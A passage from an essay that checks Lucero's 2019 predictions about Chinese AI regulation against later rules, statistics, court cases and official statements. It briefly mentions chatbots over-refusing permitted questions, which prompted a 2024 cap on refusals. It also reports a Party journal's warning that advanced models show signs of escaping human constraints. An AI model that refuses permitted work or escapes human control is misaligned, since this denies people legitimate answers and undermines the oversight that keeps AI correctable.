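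The state did not monopolize the definitions either. Lucero expected the government to gain power by controlling what "AI" means, but it regulated a good deal of AI without defining the word. The rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, never use the term "artificial intelligence". Regulators also adopted the term "deep synthesis" from Tencent, which had promoted it because it sounded less alarming than "deepfakes".

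The second claim, about the state's own conduct, has held up better. The CAC's rules apply mainly to companies that provide services to the public, and they do little to restrict police surveillance or the software that monitors officials. The best test is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, because it also applies to government bodies. Those bodies may handle personal information only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require, and they must normally tell people about it.

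But a government body can skip the notice if giving it would interfere with its duties, and it faces much lighter penalties than a company. A company can be fined up to 50 million RMB or 5% of its annual turnover for a serious violation. A government body can be ordered by a superior or supervising agency to correct the problem, and the officials responsible may be disciplined. The law now requires more of the state than it did in 2019, but the government still mostly supervises itself.

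### Did the rules become clearer?

Lucero asks whether new laws and regulations will bring clarity and writes, "At this juncture, I think the answer is no" (p. 114). The generative AI rules are a good test of this, because the CAC published a draft in April 2023 and a much looser final version three months later.

Regulators finished the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They soon decided that these rules, written for deepfakes, did not suit chatbots, and the CAC hurried to draft new ones. The draft required AI output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. Companies and scholars objected, and the final version was, in Sheehan's words, "significantly less restrictive".

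| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Must be true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the problem and report it |
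| Security assessment and registration | All services offered to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if not offered to the public in mainland China |

The final rules were easier to follow but not always more precise. A company knows it cannot make a chatbot accurate every time, but it is harder to know how much effort counts as "effective measures".

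In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee answered part of that question in a technical document. The committee told developers to reject a training data source if more than 5% of a sample from it was illegal or harmful. Developers had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. A model also had to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions.

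The document also listed questions that a model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and allowed it to refuse no more than 5% of the list. This limits overcompliance, which Lucero had considered useful to the central government.

The document gave companies a clearer procedure, but its numbers don't define a harmful answer, and the political standard stayed about as vague as before. The document lists 31 risks, including damage to the national image, and someone still has to decide whether a particular sentence does such damage.

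Privacy law improved more. The Cybersecurity Law had left consent undefined, but the Personal Information Protection Law requires it to be informed, voluntary and explicit, so a company can no longer safely rely on a drafter's remark that silence is enough. The newer law also requires separate consent for sensitive information and lists situations in which a company does not need consent, such as when it must use the data to carry out a contract.

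Liability is still unclear. Zhi lists the division of responsibility among developers, providers and users as one of the main gaps in Chinese AI law. Lucero asked a similar question about self-driving cars seven years earlier.

The number of standards has grown, reaching nearly 200 by August 2026, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Chen reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), that the authorities were also building a benchmark to test models for problems such as data leaks and false answers. The number of standards is little evidence of how clear they are, and new rules can add to the confusion. Sheehan notes that regulators prefer to issue a new rule when an old one falls short, and accept some confusion among companies in order to keep up.

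Writing rules for particular uses is close to Lucero's first recommendation, and the government seems to be keeping this approach. In October 2026 a State Council meeting called for different measures for different industries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). Some of the categories are very broad, though. For example, the rules on recommendation algorithms cover both social media feeds and the estimated waiting time for a food delivery.

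Clear rules also matter less if officials seldom enforce them. Zhang argues that China's AI rules look strict but the government applies them leniently, and that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Zhang sees much of China's AI law as a signal to industry that the state wants growth.

This leniency partly contradicts Lucero, who expected companies to be more frightened than encouraged. But it can coexist with strategic ambiguity, because a company that stays in business thanks to officials' choice not to apply a rule strictly has good reason to keep those officials happy.

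### Rules for other countries

Lucero thought China wanted uniform global AI standards that it could heavily influence (p. 137). In 2023, Sheehan saw international leadership as a bonus for China, not a main reason for its rules. If Chinese officials had mostly wanted to lead the world, they would probably not have started with recommendation algorithms, which got little attention in international AI debates. Chinese policy analysts had even hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it was taking too long.

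International leadership has since become a bigger priority for China. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) reported that by 4 November the NPC Standing Committee was considering whether to ratify the agreement founding the new organization. A national AI law had not yet reached China's legislators.

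## Did companies, courts and officials react as Lucero feared?

### Industry targets and results

China's AI industry grew much faster than its AI legislation. The AI Development Plan called for a core AI industry worth over 400 billion RMB by 2025. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion RMB, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target.

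Lucero warned that it is easier to claim victory in a contest nobody has defined (pp. 111–112), and the meaning of the official figures does seem to have changed. The table gives them in billions of RMB. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published growth rates or shares.

| Year | "Core" AI industry | Wider "AI industry" |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 | about 263 |
| 2020 | – | 303 |
| 2022 | about 508 | – |
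| 2023 | 578 | – |
| 2024 | about 700 | – |
| 2025 | over 1,200 | – |

The 2019 core figure comes from a vice minister of industry quoted in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The wider series comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the same ministry. Its data centre reported 303.1 billion RMB for 2020, up 15.1% from 2019 (Xinhua 2021), which puts its 2019 figure at about five times the vice minister's.

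By February 2023, however, the core industry had passed 500 billion RMB, according to a ministry official cited by Xinhua. China Daily (2024) reported that growth then slowed to 13.9% in 2023. The definition of "core" probably changed, since the reported size of the industry grew tenfold in about three years and then by 14%. The later "core" figures look more like a continuation of the wider series.

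Whether China met its 2020 target of a core AI industry worth over 150 billion RMB therefore depends on how the industry is measured. By the narrower measure, the industry would have had to almost triple from its 2019 size in a year, while by the wider measure it was already twice the target. Deloitte's (2021) forecast for 2021 implies a figure in between, about 158 billion RMB for 2020.

The 2025 result depends less on which estimate is used, because every recent one is far above 400 billion RMB. But if the industry as narrowly defined in 2019 had grown only as fast as the wider figures suggest, it would have reached about 230 billion RMB by 2025 and missed the target. It may have grown faster, but nobody seems to have published a consistent series that would show whether it did.

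Even the recent figures are hard to reconcile. Beijing's municipal government (2025) valued the city's core industry at nearly 350 billion RMB in 2024 and called this half the national total. Li's figure for 2025 would then mean that the national industry grew by about 70% in a year. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) carried an article predicting that the industry would pass 1.2 trillion RMB in 2026, after growing by nearly 30%. The article may have meant 2025, but its growth rate would then put the 2024 total at about 920 billion RMB rather than 700 billion.

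Chinese statisticians have complained about the problem. Peng Gang, Peng Xiaoxiao and Chen Dandan's *人工智能统计与核算问题研究* (2022) found no agreed standard for measuring AI in China or elsewhere and proposed separating AI's foundations, products and applications. Zhu, Geng and He's *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026) still saw an "urgent need" to clarify what the statistics cover. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak's *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses similar difficulties in the United States, so loose figures are not necessarily a sign of political pressure.

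Chinese AI models are better evidence of progress than the revenue figures. By 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights were Chinese, though they trailed the strongest closed American models by some months. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering article, Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, but this is a rough measure because one company's automated systems may download the same model many times. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees is stronger evidence. The chairs said that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They had some reason to stress how widely the models had spread, but little reason to praise them,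 because they want the government to discourage their use.

This is strong evidence against reading China's AI push as mainly rhetorical, but weaker evidence about whether the AI Development Plan worked. Lucero expected vague rules to help the government protect its chosen "national champions" from competition (pp. 146–147). By 2018 the science ministry had named five, adding the computer-vision company SenseTime to the four it chose in 2017. Alibaba, one of the original four, became a leading developer of open models. But DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and was not on the list.

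### Control over the companies

Lucero cites Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, as saying that technology companies should stay on good terms with the government but not marry it (p. 121). In October 2020 Ma publicly criticized China's financial regulators, and within days they halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion RMB in April 2021 for abusing its dominant position.

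The case of the ride-hailing company Didi fits Lucero's theory more closely. Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, when no published rule clearly required a data security review first. Two days later the CAC, the internet regulator, opened an investigation. It then revised its rules to require a review before a platform with data on more than a million users lists abroad. In July 2022 it fined Didi just over 8 billion RMB for violations that included collecting 107 million pieces of passengers' facial recognition data. Didi may well have broken privacy rules, but it learned what the state expected of its listing only afterwards. This is close to what Lucero describes as strategic ambiguity.

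The state also obtained more of the small stakes that Lucero calls "special management shares" (p. 122), now better known as golden shares. Reuters reported in August 2021 that a state-backed investor had taken a 1% stake and a board seat in one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. These deals confirm that the Party wanted a say inside the companies, especially over content, but they don't show how often its directors overrule managers.

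Overcompliance is harder to document, because outsiders can see that a chatbot refused a question but not whether the law required it to. The best evidence is indirect. In 2024 the national standards committee limited how often a model may refuse permitted questions, which suggests that developers were inclined to block too much.

The campaign did not last. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Two months later legislators passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which promises private firms equal treatment and restricts arbitrary fines. In 2024 Zhang had already described the regulation of AI as lenient. Lucero was right about the state's reach into technology companies, but fear did not stop them from building competitive models. Most of the pressure in 2020–2022 came from policy on competition, finance and data security,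 so little of it can be attributed to vague AI rules.

### The courts

Lucero was "not aware of any civil cases" in which an individual sued over an unfair algorithm (p. 166). There had been at least one close example. A woman named Zhu Ye sued Baidu because advertisements based on her searches followed her to other websites. She won at first, but the Nanjing Intermediate Court reversed the decision in 2015. Lucero also mentions a privacy suit against Baidu on page 113. Several plaintiffs have won since:

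| Case | Court and date | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Bing v. Hangzhou Safari Park | Fuyang District Court, November 2020; Hangzhou Intermediate Court, April 2021 | The park made annual-pass holders switch from fingerprints to face recognition | 1,038 RMB and deletion of Guo's facial data; the appeal court added the fingerprints |
| Hu v. Ctrip | Keqiao District Court, Shaoxing, July 2021 | The travel site charged a loyal customer 2,889 RMB for a room the hotel priced at about 1,378 RMB | 4,777 RMB |
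| Li v. Liu | Beijing Internet Court, November 2023 | A blogger used, without permission, an image Li had made with AI | Copyright recognized; apology and 500 RMB |
| Yin v. several technology and media companies | Beijing Internet Court, April 2024 | Companies used a voice actor's recordings to create an AI voice | Apology and 250,000 RMB |

Guo filed suit in October 2019, at about the time Lucero's article came out. The case was mainly about whether the park could change a contract's terms, and the Ctrip case was more about misleading prices than the algorithm itself. The two Beijing cases were about ownership and identity. McLellan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that courts tended to require "sufficient" human input for copyright, though the case law was not yet conclusive.

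In a judgment reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a user's claim against a chatbot's developer. The chatbot had given the user false information about a college and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise and that the developer was liable only if it was at fault. The ruling gives developers a partial answer to Lucero's question about responsibility.

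The Supreme People's Court also did more than Lucero expected. In July 2021 it issued an interpretation telling lower courts to treat the unlawful use of face recognition in places such as hotels and shopping centres as a violation of personal rights. In December 2022 it told judges that AI could assist them but not decide cases. This formally addresses Lucero's worry about software that flags "abnormal judgments" (p. 162), though a judge may still hesitate to depart from its suggestions.

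The defendants in all these cases were companies or private individuals. There appears to be no well-known judgment in which a Chinese court ordered a government body to stop using an algorithm or to compensate someone for its effects. In the clearest recent abuse, in June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave 1,317 people red Covid health codes, which restricted their movement. Most of them were trying to recover savings frozen at rural banks. After a public outcry, the government responded through internal discipline, with the city's Party discipline body punishing five officials.

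Lucero cites the legal scholar Ben Liebman's view that innovations in Chinese courts usually protect judges from criticism rather than expand their authority (p. 160). The new cases are consistent with this. Courts have been willing to settle small disputes between private parties, which is more than Lucero predicted, but they have not become a check on the state's use of AI.

### Who may talk about the risks

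Lucero thought that raising concerns about AI "could be politically dangerous" (p. 157). This was already doubtful for some risks. Lucero reports a 2018 lecture in which Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told national legislators that China lagged in AI law and risk management and should not overhype the technology (p. 163).

Senior figures have since gone much further. Two months after the state security minister called for a system to control AI risks, the Party's theory journal published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in November 2026. The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest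 language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments, which included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025. It links existing universities and institutes and represents them abroad, but it is not a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model.

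Economic criticism is also acceptable. In *人工智能产业快速发展中所面临的挑战*, Xinhua's China Economic Information Service (2026) listed problems including an unbalanced supply chain, polluted training data and uncertain returns on investment.

Criticism of the state's own power is treated differently. In 2024 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote a social media post criticizing a government plan for a national internet ID, and the post soon disappeared. A single subject can also be safe for some people to raise and dangerous for others. Journalists and academics could expose food delivery riders' conditions and help bring about new rules, but Chen Guojiang, a rider who organized other riders and publicized their complaints, spent most of 2021 in detention.

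Lucero's test was whether a Chinese company's ethics committee could discuss surveillance in Xinjiang (p. 168). A partial answer came in December 2020, when the American research firm IPVM and The New York Times revealed that Alibaba's cloud business had developed software that could identify Uyghur faces. Alibaba said that it was dismayed and that no customer had used the feature. It was responding to criticism from abroad, and it did not question the government's policy.

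Lucero's prediction was therefore too broad. People inside the system can discuss even human extinction, as long as they attribute the danger to the technology, foreign rivals or careless companies. It is much riskier to call the government's own use of AI dangerous, or to organize the people it affects.

### Officials and local governments

There is fairly strong evidence that officials are cautious, but most of it concerns policies other than AI. Erik Wang's *Frightened Mandarins* (2022) found that local officials proposed fewer development projects when anti-corruption investigations reached their area. That supports Lucero's account of fear in the bureaucracy, though AI policy did not cause the caution Wang found.

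The leadership acknowledges that some digital tools have added to officials' work. In December 2023 the Party's cyberspace commission issued guidelines against "formalism at the fingertips", the pointless reporting that officials have to do through government apps and chat groups. This resembles the rising costs in Lucero's definition of institutional decay, but the complaint was about ordinary software, and the Party was trying to fix the problem.

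Lucero expected officials to exaggerate their success in AI (p. 155). This was reasonable, since Chinese media had reported in 2018 that five regions had told companies to falsify figures (p. 154). No comparable scandal over AI statistics seems to have become public, but exaggeration would be hard to detect. In December 2024, for example, the Beijing government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024) announced that the city would meet the goal of its three-year AI plan a year early, with core output of over 300 billion RMB. Six months later, the figure for the same year was nearly 350 billion. The growth may be real, but the city government that reports it also benefits from it.

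Wasteful investment in data centres is the best evidence that AI policy itself has distorted local government. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (2025) that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Chinese media cited by Chen reported that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Local officials had wanted to show growth and please the central government, and many developers had little experience with AI. Some of the waste arose because investors misjudged which chips and locations customers would want, but the political incentives are close to those Lucero described.

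The central government noticed, though. In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Under chaotic ambiguity, the leadership would no longer know what was going wrong or be able to respond. In this case it apparently knew about the problem, but only after local governments had spent the money.

Local governments have also kept experimenting, although Lucero thought they were becoming too frightened to do so (pp. 155–156). In August 2022, Shenzhen passed a regulation to promote the AI industry, and Shanghai followed in September, although China had no national AI law. Shenzhen's regulation let companies test low-risk products that did not yet meet a national standard. A separate Shenzhen regulation, in force from August 2022, set out who pays when a self-driving car causes an accident. If there is no driver, the owner or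 manager compensates the victim and can then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. Wang and colleagues see such local trials as a step towards national standards.

These cities are rich and had the central government's permission to experiment, so they may not be typical, but they are still evidence against a general collapse of initiative. AI policy has probably contributed to waste. There is little sign that it has made officials more timid or institutions less able to share information, though researchers would need data from inside the bureaucracy to rule those effects out.

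### What Lucero said later

Lucero's later statements are more positive about Chinese AI than the 2019 article. In 2019 Lucero worried that political pressure would discourage experiment and open discussion. In Wang Wenwen's interview *AI devt in China, the US should be two galaxies* (2025), Lucero credited China's progress to state investment, talent and a "pretty vibrant ecosystem" of experts who could debate and try out ideas. Lucero also said that regulation, "for now", left room for AI development, particularly by smaller companies. The interview is weak evidence that Lucero's views on China's institutions had changed, because it appeared in Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper that was unlikely to publish harsh criticism of the Party.

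Lucero's views on regulation have changed less. In Xiao Zehui's *Global Perspectives* (2025), an interview for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Lucero said that governance was still falling behind the technology and that declarations based on broad values invited subjective interpretations. Lucero recommended building local regulatory capacity, much as in 2019, but also saw a place for flexible standards in experimental fields. In other fields, Lucero said, firm law could encourage investment by making the rules clear and stable.

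Lucero also remained wary of treating AI as a contest. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024), an essay for Project Syndicate, discussed what official and unofficial dialogue between the United States and China could still achieve. In the Global Times interview, Lucero argued that open-source models let countries compete in ways that benefit both sides, and warned that a narrow focus on national security would lead to a "race to the bottom". Lucero did not mention institutional decay in either interview.
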